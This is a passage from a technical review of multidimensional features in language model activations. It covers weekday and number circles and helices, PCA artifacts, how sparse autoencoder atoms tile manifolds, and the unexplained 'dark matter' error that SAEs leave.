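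The SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering method. Engels and colleagues instead linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible and interesting. All the atoms merge into one cluster if the cutoff is too low, and each atom is left on its own if it is too high, but the weekday cluster appears over a fairly wide range in between.

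In Mistral's circles for days and months, tokens for "weekend" lie between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. These intermediate points support the interpretation that the circles are continuous.

Engels and colleagues found only two or three clear cases among thousands of clusters, and they say they do not know whether these features are rare or their clustering misses them. One of their theorems gives some reason to expect such features to be rare. The number of nearly perpendicular subspaces it guarantees in d dimensions grows like e^(C d δ²/m²), where m is the largest dimension of a subspace, δ the permitted overlap and C a constant. For planes, the exponent is a quarter of what it is for single directions, so a network that used many planes might have room for far fewer features. However, their upper bound is vastly higher than this guarantee, so the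 actual reduction could be small. They also point out that real networks could mix a few planes with many single directions.

The method could also easily miss features, because it can only find those whose atoms lie close together in a particular SAE, and because its final step relied on a person looking at plots.

Joshua Engels raises the same doubt as Olah in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a later post about attempts to find multidimensional features directly. He writes that some groups of atoms have related meanings but may be just correlated one-dimensional features, and that researchers have only a few known cases, such as the circles, to check a method against. The indices do not resolve this doubt. Suppose one direction represents storms and another represents official warnings, and both tend to be strong in the same texts. Unless the cloud of activations is Gaussian, there may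 be no rotation that makes the coordinates independent, so the indices could class the pair as irreducible. A researcher who can predict where each value of the concept should lie can run a more demanding test.

### Fitting a named curve

Suppose a concept has values a, such as the numbers 0 to 99, and h_a is the activation for value a, or the average activation if there are many. A named curve is a short list of functions of a, written B(a), and a linear regression finds the matrix C that makes C B(a) as close as possible to h_a. After subtracting the mean activation, the usual candidates are:

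- a line: B(a) = [a]
- a polynomial of degree m: B(a) = [a, a², …, aᵐ]
- a circle with period T: B(a) = [cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)]
- a helix: the circle's two functions together with a

The regression determines where the curve lies in activation space and how far it is stretched along each axis, so a "circle" can come out as an ellipse. But the functions fix the order of the values along the curve.

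The natural benchmark is PCA with as many components as the curve has functions. A curve built from m functions lies in a flat subspace of at most m dimensions, and PCA finds the best such subspace, so the curve can never have a higher R² than PCA on the data used for fitting. The test is how close the curve's R² comes to PCA's, because PCA has much more freedom to fit the data. With nine components and 100 numbers, PCA chooses 900 coordinates freely, nine for each number, while the curve computes all of them from a formula.

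A stricter version leaves some values out of the regression and predicts their activations from the formula:

held-out R² = 1 − Σ‖h_a − C B(a)‖² ÷ Σ‖h_a − h̄‖²

Both sums run over the held-out values, and h̄ is the mean over the other values. PCA has an advantage in this comparison because it reconstructs a held-out activation by projecting that same activation onto components learned from the other values, while the curve must predict the activation without using it. A score close to PCA's is therefore a good result for the curve.

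### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the most detailed use of this approach in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three language models on all 10,000 sums a + b where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They first looked for structure in GPT-J's activations after its first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component varied roughly linearly with the number. A Fourier transform, which breaks the variation across the numbers 0 to 360 into regular cycles, also showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods make sense for decimal numbers, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and odd and even numbers alternate with a period of 2. They therefore proposed a generalized helix, with one linear term and a sine and cosine for each of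 the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because the number system is decimal. This gives nine functions, but only eight contribute, because the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not score the fit mainly by R². They used activation patching, which replaces an activation during a run and measures the effect on the output. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They then measured how far this raised the model's score (its logit) for the correct answer to a + b. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J from patching in the real activation, and the rise from each method as a percentage of it. Each figure is for the best layer, and the table includes tasks other than addition:

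| Task | Rise from the real activation | PCA | Helix | Circles without the line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

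For addition, the helix does better than PCA with nine components and far better than a polynomial with nine terms. The helix can do better than PCA even though PCA explains at least as much of the variance in the same data, because the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that matter for addition.

In the table, the helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as a sign that the activations contain structure the helix misses. The evidence that the shape is a helix, and not just a set of circles, is also fairly weak, since removing the linear term lowers the figure for addition only from 86% to 82%. The drop may be small partly because the circle with period 100 can replace much of the linear term. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the circle's sine has a correlation of −0.78 with a, and the fitted directions for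 the two terms overlapped noticeably, while most of the others were close to perpendicular.

Several controls make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA when its predictions for the other 20% were patched in. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no real effect on the answers. When a helix with period 100 was fitted to all the numbers that do not end in 3, the omitted numbers projected to roughly the right places in its space, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example. The helix and circles also beat the baselines in Pythia and Llama for most choices of the number of functions.

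Another experiment in the paper shows that a high R² can be misleading. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's activations for numbers, with an R² of 0.997. They then tried to add numbers using their positions on the line, counting a sum as correct if the right answer was the number closest to the total of the two positions. For answers up to 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. This R² appears to measure how well the activations predict the number, rather than how much of the activations' variance a line explains. With 50 components and only 100 numbers, even random labels would give an R² of about 0.5.

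### Removing what is already explained

A curve in the activations may not show up in a PCA plot if other things vary more. In the first version of their paper, Engels and colleagues address this problem with a method they call explanation via regression. They choose some functions of the input, regress the activations on them, examine the residuals and add a new function to account for what they find. They repeat this until the functions explain most of the variance.

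Engels and colleagues used regression to look for a circle in Mistral 7B's activations at the last token of questions such as "two days from Monday". The 49 questions combined seven starting days with seven durations. The later layers must represent the answer somewhere, but the leading principal components showed no circle for it. They then regressed the layer 25 activations on a 0/1 indicator for each starting day and each duration. The first two principal components of the residuals showed a clear circle, with the seven possible answers in order.

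R² needs a baseline here as well, because there are few activations relative to the number of indicators. The indicators for the starting day and duration amount to 12 free functions, which would explain about 25% of the variance in 49 activations even if they were irrelevant. For an attention head in layer 28, adding indicators for the answer raised R² from 0.39 to 0.73. Six irrelevant functions would have added about 0.10, so most of the increase is real.

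Indicators can fit any arrangement of the seven answers, so this increase shows only that the head's output depends on the answer. Replacing the indicators with one sine and one cosine would test whether the answers form a circle. If these two functions captured nearly all of the increase, a circle would be a good description.

### Too few values and too many functions

Weekday circles look convincing partly because there are so few points to contradict them. If n class means were placed at random in activation space, a regression on m functions would still explain m/(n − 1) of the variance among them on average:

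| Curve | 7 weekdays | 12 months | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (1 function) | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| Circle (2 functions) | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| Helix with one period (3 functions) | 50% | 27% | 3% |

Adding periods makes a close fit by chance more likely. Three sine and cosine pairs fit any arrangement of seven days exactly, and 99 Fourier terms do the same for 100 numbers. But the number helix has only eight usable functions for 100 numbers, so by chance it would explain about 8% of the variance.

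The simplest way to check whether the order of the values matters is to permute the labels. One refits the same curve with the activations assigned to the wrong days and compares the R² with the original. Seven days have only 360 distinct circular orders if direction is ignored, so one can try them all, and the strongest possible result is that the true order fits best of the 360. Twelve months have about 20 million orders.

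Testing the fit on held-out values is a better way to detect too many Fourier terms, because a curve flexible enough to fit any data will usually predict those values badly. The periods should also be chosen without using the held-out values. A peak in a Fourier spectrum can depend on how many numbers are analysed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360.

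A fit to class means also leaves out the variation within each class. If differences between the weekday means account for 40% of the variance in the activations, and a circle explains 90% of that share, the circle explains only 36% of the total variance. Both the 90% and the 36% are worth reporting.

### Curves that PCA produces by itself

A curve can pass tests with permuted labels and held-out values and still be misleading, because PCA tends to produce arcs and waves when nearby values of a concept have similar activations, whether or not the network represents anything periodic.

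Neuroscientists know this problem from recordings of brain cells. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Suppose every neuron i responds with the same single bump of activity over time, z(t), scaled by its own strength aᵢ. The recordings then vary along one direction only, and PCA finds one component. Now suppose each neuron's bump is shifted in time by a small amount τᵢ. Its response becomes

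aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

The second term in the approximation adds another direction to the data, and activity along it follows the slope of the bump, first positive and then negative. The next term adds a component that changes sign twice. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although every neuron produced a single bump.

Maxwell Shinn named such patterns phantom oscillations in a 2023 paper. Dyer and Kording's commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), warns that methods like PCA optimize particular statistical properties of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics, describes the typical signature of phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more variance.

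An extreme case is a random walk of many steps, each in a fresh random direction, in a space with far more dimensions than steps. The path has no period, yet its k-th principal component follows a cosine with k half-cycles from start to end, and the variance along that component falls as 1/k². The first two components hold 76% of the variance. Plotted against each other, they form a parabolic arch, because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1 makes the second a quadratic function of the first. Plotting the second component against the third gives a loop that crosses itself, which someone expecting a circle could easily mistake for one.

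Activations that vary smoothly can look periodic even if there is no circle. To control for this, one can generate artificial data that vary smoothly but have no cycles, such as random walks, and measure how much variance falls at each frequency. This gives a null spectrum, and only frequencies that are stronger in the real activations are evidence of a periodic feature. Permuting the labels does not control for smoothness because it destroys the smoothness along with the order, so the true order will beat the shuffled ones even without a circle. Testing on held-out values does not help much either, since any smooth curve predicts a missing point from its neighbours.

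Smoothness alone does not seem to explain the short periods of the number helix, because it favours slow waves and so would not give GPT-J separate peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The period of 100 is much less certain, because smoothness would produce something close to one slow cycle over the whole range. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about low frequencies. *From Neurons to Neutrons* uses the same reasoning to defend its plots. Its network's embeddings of proton numbers separate odd from even, which the paper argues goes beyond what noise would produce.

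The curves for weekdays and months also close, which is further evidence that these features are cyclic. A sequence that was merely smooth would not be expected to place Sunday next to Monday. The circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 is more doubtful, since 1999 does not lead back to 1900 and an ordinary smooth sequence could bend into a similar shape.

The same caution applies to the curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for the different counts form a twisting one-dimensional curve, and six principal components account for about 95% of the variance among them. This is strong evidence that the counts do not lie on a straight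 line. But the first six components of a long random walk would account for 91%, so neither the concentration of variance nor the twists show that the network needs this particular shape. The paper supports that claim better by tracing how attention heads rotate the curve to compare the current count with the line width.

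## How well can single directions reconstruct a multidimensional feature?

Single directions can reconstruct a multidimensional feature as accurately as one likes, even if the feature really is a circle or a sphere. This requires more atoms in the dictionary, or more of them active at once.

### Covering a circle

Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n atoms at equal angles in the same plane. If only one atom can be active at a time, the best choice for any point is the nearest atom. Let φ be the angle between them. The best score is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. Since φ varies evenly between −π/n and π/n and the variance of the points is 1,

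FVU = average of sin² φ = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

For large n, this error is close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter. A TopK SAE that keeps one atom can achieve this error, because the nearest atom has the largest dot product with the point, and that dot product is cos φ.

With two active atoms, the error can be zero. Three atoms at 120° to one another are enough, because every point lies between two neighbouring atoms and is a non-negative combination of them. If scores could be negative, two perpendicular atoms would be enough. Four atoms, an opposed pair along each of two perpendicular axes, can also give zero error. That is one more atom than necessary, but a ReLU encoder can compute the scores exactly, since each score is a coordinate or its negative, with values below zero set to zero.

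The table compares the two approaches. Its last column gives (n/π) tan(π/n), the average sum of the scores when two neighbouring atoms reconstruct each point exactly.

| Atoms | FVU, one active | Sum of scores, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.3% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.00 |

These figures assume that the feature takes every value on the circle, unlike the seven weekdays, which need only one atom each.

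### Why a sparsity penalty favours many atoms

Engels and colleagues argue that a dictionary should contain many atoms in the plane of a circle. If it had only two there, both would have to be active to reconstruct the feature. Training penalizes the number of active atoms, so it should produce many atoms in the plane, with only a few active for each point. Their clustering search depends on such atoms pointing in similar directions, and it recovered the circles in synthetic activations.

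Most SAEs with a penalty penalise the sum of the scores instead of the number of active atoms, and the table shows that this also favours more atoms. The sum cannot fall below 1, because a mixture of unit vectors is never longer than the total of its scores. Going from four atoms to eight removes about 80% of the excess above 1, so adding more atoms reduces the penalty only slightly. A ReLU encoder can only approximate the ideal scores for eight or more atoms, so the reduction is even smaller in a real SAE.

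In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of this kind on a circle. The larger SAEs tiled the circle, with each atom active on a shorter arc. Using more atoms reduced the total loss only slightly, but the loss kept falling until dozens of atoms represented the circle.

### How the number of atoms grows with dimension

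Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound for features of any dimension. Suppose a feature fills a sphere of radius t, or at least a patch of one, in a subspace of m dimensions, and the SAE uses at most r atoms at once to reconstruct it. To bring every point within a distance ε, the number of atoms n must satisfy

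n ≥ C (t/ε)^((m − r)/r)  for r < m

where C does not depend on ε. When r reaches m the exponent is zero, and m atoms with signed scores reconstruct the feature exactly.

The proof compares the area of the patch with the area that groups of atoms can cover. Any r atoms span a subspace of at most r dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band. The band's area shrinks at least as fast as (ε/t)^(m − r). There are at most r nʳ groups of r or fewer atoms, and their bands together must cover the patch. So nʳ must grow at least in proportion to (t/ε)^(m − r), and taking the r-th root gives the bound. Atoms that point partly out of the feature's subspace do not help, because projecting them into it never moves them further from the feature's points.

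With one active atom, halving the permitted error doubles the number of atoms needed for a circle, but multiplies it by 128 for m = 8 and by 32,768 for m = 16. The same comparison of areas gives a lower bound on the number of atoms. If a single atom with a non-negative coefficient must reconstruct each point with at most 25% of its squared length missing, a circle needs 6 atoms, and a sphere needs at least 35 in four dimensions, about 790 in eight and about 285,000 in sixteen. With 16 atoms active at once, 32 atoms in opposed pairs would reconstruct the sixteen-dimensional feature exactly.

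Each atom also needs training examples. Dalili and Mahdavi show that n atoms active one at a time need on the order of n log n examples, using the coupon collector's problem (how many random draws it takes to see every item at least once). For 285,000 atoms, n log n is about 3.6 million occurrences of a single feature.

Two of the theorem's conditions limit how it applies to language models. First, the feature must fill a patch of the sphere, so the m in the exponent is an embedding dimension that the feature uses fully. Dalili and Mahdavi call m the intrinsic dimension. A thin curve that winds through many dimensions takes far fewer atoms to cover. For example, the number helix lies in an eight-dimensional subspace, but 100 atoms would reconstruct its 100 values exactly. Second, fewer than m atoms must be active for the feature, but an SAE with 64 active atoms could easily use the two that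 a circle needs.

### Does training lead to splitting?

Training may not produce an exact reconstruction of a feature, even when a small set of atoms could give one. Dalili and Mahdavi analyse an SAE that minimises half the squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of score. They start with m perpendicular atoms, one along each axis of the feature's subspace, and allow signed scores. With this penalty, it is optimal to shrink each score's magnitude by λ, which leaves an error of size λ along every axis. When all the coordinates are positive, these errors add up to a vector of length λ√m along the diagonal.

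Adding an atom that points along the diagonal lowers the loss, because while its score is small, each unit of score reduces the error term by λ√m and adds only λ to the penalty. They prove that adding an atom along any other direction in the subspace, except the axes, also lowers the loss for some of the points. They also prove that the set of axes is not even a local minimum if the dictionary contains spare copies of the axis atoms, because rotating one copy towards the diagonal by any angle, however small, lowers the average loss.

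The incentive grows with the number of dimensions. With one pair of opposite directions on each axis, the scores for a unit vector sum to an average of 1.27 in two dimensions (a circle) and 3.24 in sixteen. The minimum is 1 in both cases.

The theorems show that better dictionaries exist close to the axes, but they don't show where training ends up. They therefore don't establish the claim, made in one version of the paper's abstract, that this process drives "any trained dictionary" into the regime where the number of atoms is exponential. They also assume that a single feature is spread uniformly over a sphere and that each point gets the best possible scores, which a one-layer encoder may be unable to compute. The later version says that the analysis does not establish that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary.

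An experiment in the later version shows TopK SAEs mostly avoiding it. The synthetic activations each combined four of 256 features, with dimensions from 1 to 16, in a space of 768 dimensions. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms. For each feature, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the atoms that made up 90% of the squared contributions to its subspace:

| Dimension of the feature | Atoms, k = 64 | Atoms, k = 32 | Explained variance, k = 64 | Explained variance, k = 32 |
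|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

The number of atoms is about twice the dimension in every row but the last, as expected if each axis is represented by an opposed pair. The last row, for sixteen-dimensional features at the smaller active count, has 647 atoms, but they tile the features poorly, leaving more than half of the variance unexplained.

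However, these SAEs had almost no atoms to spare. If the 256 features averaged about eight dimensions, giving each dimension a pair of opposed atoms would use the whole dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs with 256 atoms on a single circle, sphere or helix. With nothing else to represent, the atoms split each shape into many local pieces, even in a TopK SAE that kept four atoms active. Whether an SAE tiles a feature may therefore depend on whether it needs the atoms for other features.

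### When tiling crowds out rare features

Michaud and colleagues study this competition for atoms. They adapt a model that Ari Brill developed in 2024 to explain how neural networks improve with size. They assume that each atom serves one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular, so the total loss is a sum over features:

loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, nᵢ is the number of atoms it receives, and L is the loss that remains on a feature with that many atoms. The problem is to divide M atoms among the features to minimize the sum.

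If every feature is a single point that is either present or absent, only the first atom assigned to a feature reduces its loss. An SAE with M atoms then does best by assigning one to each of the M most common features, and a wider SAE always finds more features. If a feature is a manifold, a second, tenth or thousandth atom can still reduce its loss. When the manifold is very common, that small improvement can lower the total loss more than the first atom of a rare feature would.

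To find out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The frequency pᵢ falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss L(n) falls as n^−β. At the best division, moving an atom from one feature to another brings no gain, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

| | Total loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| β > α | M^−α | M |
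| β < α | M^−β | M^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

When β < α, which they call the pathological case, the share of atoms that lead to new features tends to zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many atoms finds only five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

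The loss curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes in both the benign and the pathological case, so it would not be enough alone to detect the problem. The number of distinct features found would be more informative, since its slope is 1 in the benign case and lower in the pathological one. But counting distinct features requires already knowing which atoms belong to the same manifold.

The covering argument suggests that tiling is more likely to crowd out rare features when the common manifolds have many dimensions than when they are circles. When n atoms tile an m-dimensional feature and one is active at a time, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(m−1)). That is n^(−2) for a circle, n^(−0.5) in five dimensions and n^(−0.29) in eight, so extra atoms stop reducing the error much sooner on a circle.

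Michaud and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained ReLU SAEs on hollow spheres. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 atoms, and β was about 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8. This figure probably overstates the danger because it describes the total loss, which includes a sparsity penalty that keeps the loss on a unit sphere at about 0.1 or above however many atoms there are. The best division of atoms depends only on how much the next atom reduces the loss, so this fixed floor makes the measured β lower than the effective one.

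When the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about 2m atoms, again an opposed pair for each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU, which sets scores below a learned threshold to zero. Because the weekday feature varies in intensity in a similar way, Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against pathological scaling in practice.

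The encoder likely explains this. An atom is active only on a short arc if its threshold is just below its highest score. A threshold that is right for one radius is too low for points further out, so the atom is active on a much wider arc there. It is too high for points closer in, where the atom may not be active at all. Without a threshold, each atom is active on half the circle, and the average sum of scores for an exact reconstruction is at least 1.27, however many atoms there are.

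This explanation would not apply to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues did not test on these shapes. TopK keeps the atoms with the highest scores, and the nearest atom on a circle still scores highest at any radius. Variation in intensity may therefore do less to prevent tiling in TopK SAEs, particularly when few atoms can be active.

### Are real SAEs in this regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they know neither α nor β for real activations. To estimate α, they took two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and sorted each one's atoms by how often they were active. On logarithmic axes, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and put the SAEs in the benign regime for any positive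 β.

That is only weak reassurance, because tiling itself flattens the curve by splitting a common feature's activity among many atoms. The frequencies of atoms are therefore a poor guide to the frequencies of features. A second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, uses exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 from studies of how language models improve with size.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly, by measuring the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarities were well above what random directions would give, but few were close to 1. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined, which had 262,000 atoms, the nearest neighbour of each of these atoms was dead, meaning it never activated in a sample of more than 250 million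 tokens. These pairs cannot be tiling anything, because only one atom in each pair works. Many of the working atoms responded to single digits or letters, and Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold there earlier in training.

An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more near-identical neighbours. These could be duplicates, because a penalty on the sum of scores barely increases when two copies of an atom split one score.

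A cutoff near 1 would also miss most of the tiling that matters. On a circle, evenly spaced atoms reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them, and eight atoms reach only 0.71. In higher dimensions, even many atoms can stay far apart. If 10,000 atoms were spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions, neighbours would be roughly 35° apart, with a similarity of about 0.8. The lack of near-duplicates in Gemma Scope is therefore evidence against very fine tiling of circles, but little evidence against tiling of features with many dimensions.

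Dalili and Mahdavi used a looser criterion. They clustered the atoms of published SAEs and divided the number of atoms in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, which they interpret as a sign that several atoms share a low-dimensional structure. But small clusters of perpendicular atoms would have ratios of about 1.25 to 1.5, because explaining 80% of the variance never requires all the components. The medians are only modestly higher, and related one-dimensional features with overlapping directions could also produce the difference.

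A low reconstruction error from a wide SAE is therefore no evidence against multidimensional features. Sixteen atoms with one active at a time can reconstruct a circle with 1.3% of its variance unexplained, and four atoms with two active at a time can reconstruct it exactly. Similar atoms do not prove that a feature is multidimensional either, since they can also be duplicates, leftovers from training or separate features that happen to overlap. The evidence is stronger if neighbouring atoms respond to neighbouring values of one concept, as Bhalla and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B.

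## How much of the error that sparse autoencoders leave could be multidimensional structure?

Single directions can reconstruct a circle or a sphere closely, but only with enough atoms. Some of the variance that real SAEs leave unexplained could therefore come from multidimensional features that they cover with too few atoms or miss altogether. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this unexplained variance, which interpretability researchers call dark matter. It starts from a finding by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI that an SAE's error falls along a power law as the dictionary grows, but towards a constant above zero. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain a component with denser structure than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise.

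### Splitting the error

Let e = x − x̂ be the error on one activation. A linear regression over many activations finds the matrix B and the vector c that bring Bx + c as close as possible to e:

e = (Bx + c) + r

The linear error is Bx + c, and the nonlinear error is the remainder r. Engels, Smith and Tegmark computed this split for 329 published SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, fitted the regression to 150,000 of them and measured R² on the rest. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. Massive activations probably matter little here, because Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU for both sets of SAEs.

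The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, which the paper's abstract summarizes as about half. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active atoms. SAE reconstructions are often slightly too short, and a linear map could easily predict that error. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. If the regression had found only this, the predicted error would point along x, but its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

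A separate regression predicted the squared length of the error, a single number for each token, and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss were much worse predictors in all but the first few layers. The same tokens also had large errors at every dictionary size. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well, though less accurately as the difference in size grew.

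### Extrapolating to wider dictionaries

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active atoms, the total error fell as the SAEs got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark therefore fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear error and a power law plus a constant to the total error. The two curves divide the unexplained variance into three parts:

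- absent features: the gap between the current total and the constant, which a wide enough SAE should close;
- linear error: the gap between the constant and the horizontal line, which remains at any width even though a linear map can predict it;
- nonlinear error: everything below the horizontal line.

For the SAE with about 16,000 atoms, the regression could predict about half of the error. As SAEs get wider, the total error falls but the nonlinear error stays constant, so the nonlinear share grows.

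The extrapolation assumes that these trends continue in dictionaries far wider than any that exist. The horizontal line also fits well only in the middle layers. In the other layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased, and it generally fell when more atoms were active.

### Why missing directions are predictable

Suppose an activation x is a sum of one-dimensional features, and the SAE has learned some of them perfectly and missed the rest. The error e is the sum of the missing features. If these lie in a subspace perpendicular to all the learned ones, projecting x onto that subspace gives e exactly. Projection is a linear map, so the regression fits e exactly and the nonlinear error is zero.

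The squared length can be predictable too. If the missing features have perpendicular directions vᵢ and each is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ, then

(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …) · x = the sum of sᵢ² over the missing features that are on = ‖e‖²

The prediction gets worse if a feature's strength varies. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between prediction and truth is about 0.90. (The paper's formula gives this value, although the paper prints 0.73 because of an arithmetic slip.)

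The projection argument also applies to a missing plane. If an SAE has no atoms for the weekday circle and no other feature shares the circle's plane, projecting x onto that plane recovers the whole missing contribution. A predictable error is therefore not evidence that the missing features are one-dimensional, and the band labelled "absent features" could contain any number of circles and spheres.

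One-dimensional features can also produce nonlinear error. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, so 16,000 atoms leave no perpendicular subspace for the missing features. Consider the extreme case in which learned and missing features are uncorrelated and both spread their variance evenly over all directions. If the missing features hold a share q of the variance, the best linear prediction of e is simply qx. It explains a share q of the error and leaves

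nonlinear error = q(1 − q)

as a share of the activations' variance. An SAE that missed 25% of the variance would have a nonlinear error of about 19%, although every feature was a single direction and the SAE had made no mistakes on the features it knew.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark ran into this problem in an appendix. They built artificial activations, each combining about 100 of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and imitated an SAE by leaving some directions out. The nonlinear error should have been zero in every case, but the variance explained by the partial sum and the linear prediction together formed a parabola, lowest in the middle, as q(1 − q) predicts. They found that the test worked much better on artificial activations made from a real SAE's atoms, and suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real ones.

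### A circle that moves from one category to the other

In the earlier example, a feature is spread evenly around a circle, with n evenly spaced atoms in its plane and one active at a time. The best reconstruction leaves an error perpendicular to the nearest atom. This error reverses direction from one side of the atom to the other, and the pattern repeats n times around the circle.

A linear map cannot follow such a pattern. For three or more atoms, symmetry forces the best linear prediction of the error to be a multiple of x itself. The multiple is F, the circle's FVU, so the prediction explains only a share F of the error:

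| Atoms | Variance left unexplained (F) | Share of the error that is linear | Nonlinear error, F(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (opposed) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 29.3% | 29.3% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The same circle can leave mostly linear or mostly nonlinear error, depending on how the SAE represents it. If the SAE does not represent the circle, all of the circle's error is linear, but once eight atoms tile it, the error is much smaller and 95% of it is nonlinear.

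The formula F(1 − F) also applies to missing one-dimensional features that are spread evenly over all directions, so this test can give identical results for those features and a tiled circle.

The squared length of the error does not cleanly distinguish them either. On the circle itself, a linear map predicts none of the variation in squared error. But the weekday feature is closer to a cone, and a linear map could use its offset from the origin to detect whether the feature is present. For a rare, finely tiled feature, presence alone explains about 56% of the variance in the squared error, because the error is zero whenever the feature is absent. So the high figures for real SAEs are compatible with a fair amount of tiling.

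The flat line for Gemma 2 9B is more informative. It is evidence against tiled circles as the main source of the nonlinear error, but much weaker evidence against high-dimensional features. Ten times as many atoms on a circle remove 99% of its error, so if circles were the main source, the nonlinear error should drop quickly as SAEs get wider. For a feature that fills a sphere in 16 dimensions, ten times as many atoms remove only about 26%. Even the evidence against circles is imperfect, because a wider SAE may also start to tile circles that it previously ignored. This would turn linear error into nonlinear error and hide the improvement on circles that were already tiled.

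If Michaud and colleagues are right that variation in intensity stops SAEs from tiling, and that SAEs instead learn a pair of opposed atoms for each axis, many multidimensional features may leave little nonlinear error. But they also suggest that a manifold of low intrinsic dimension might ripple through many other dimensions, in which case an SAE could reconstruct its main shape and miss the ripples.

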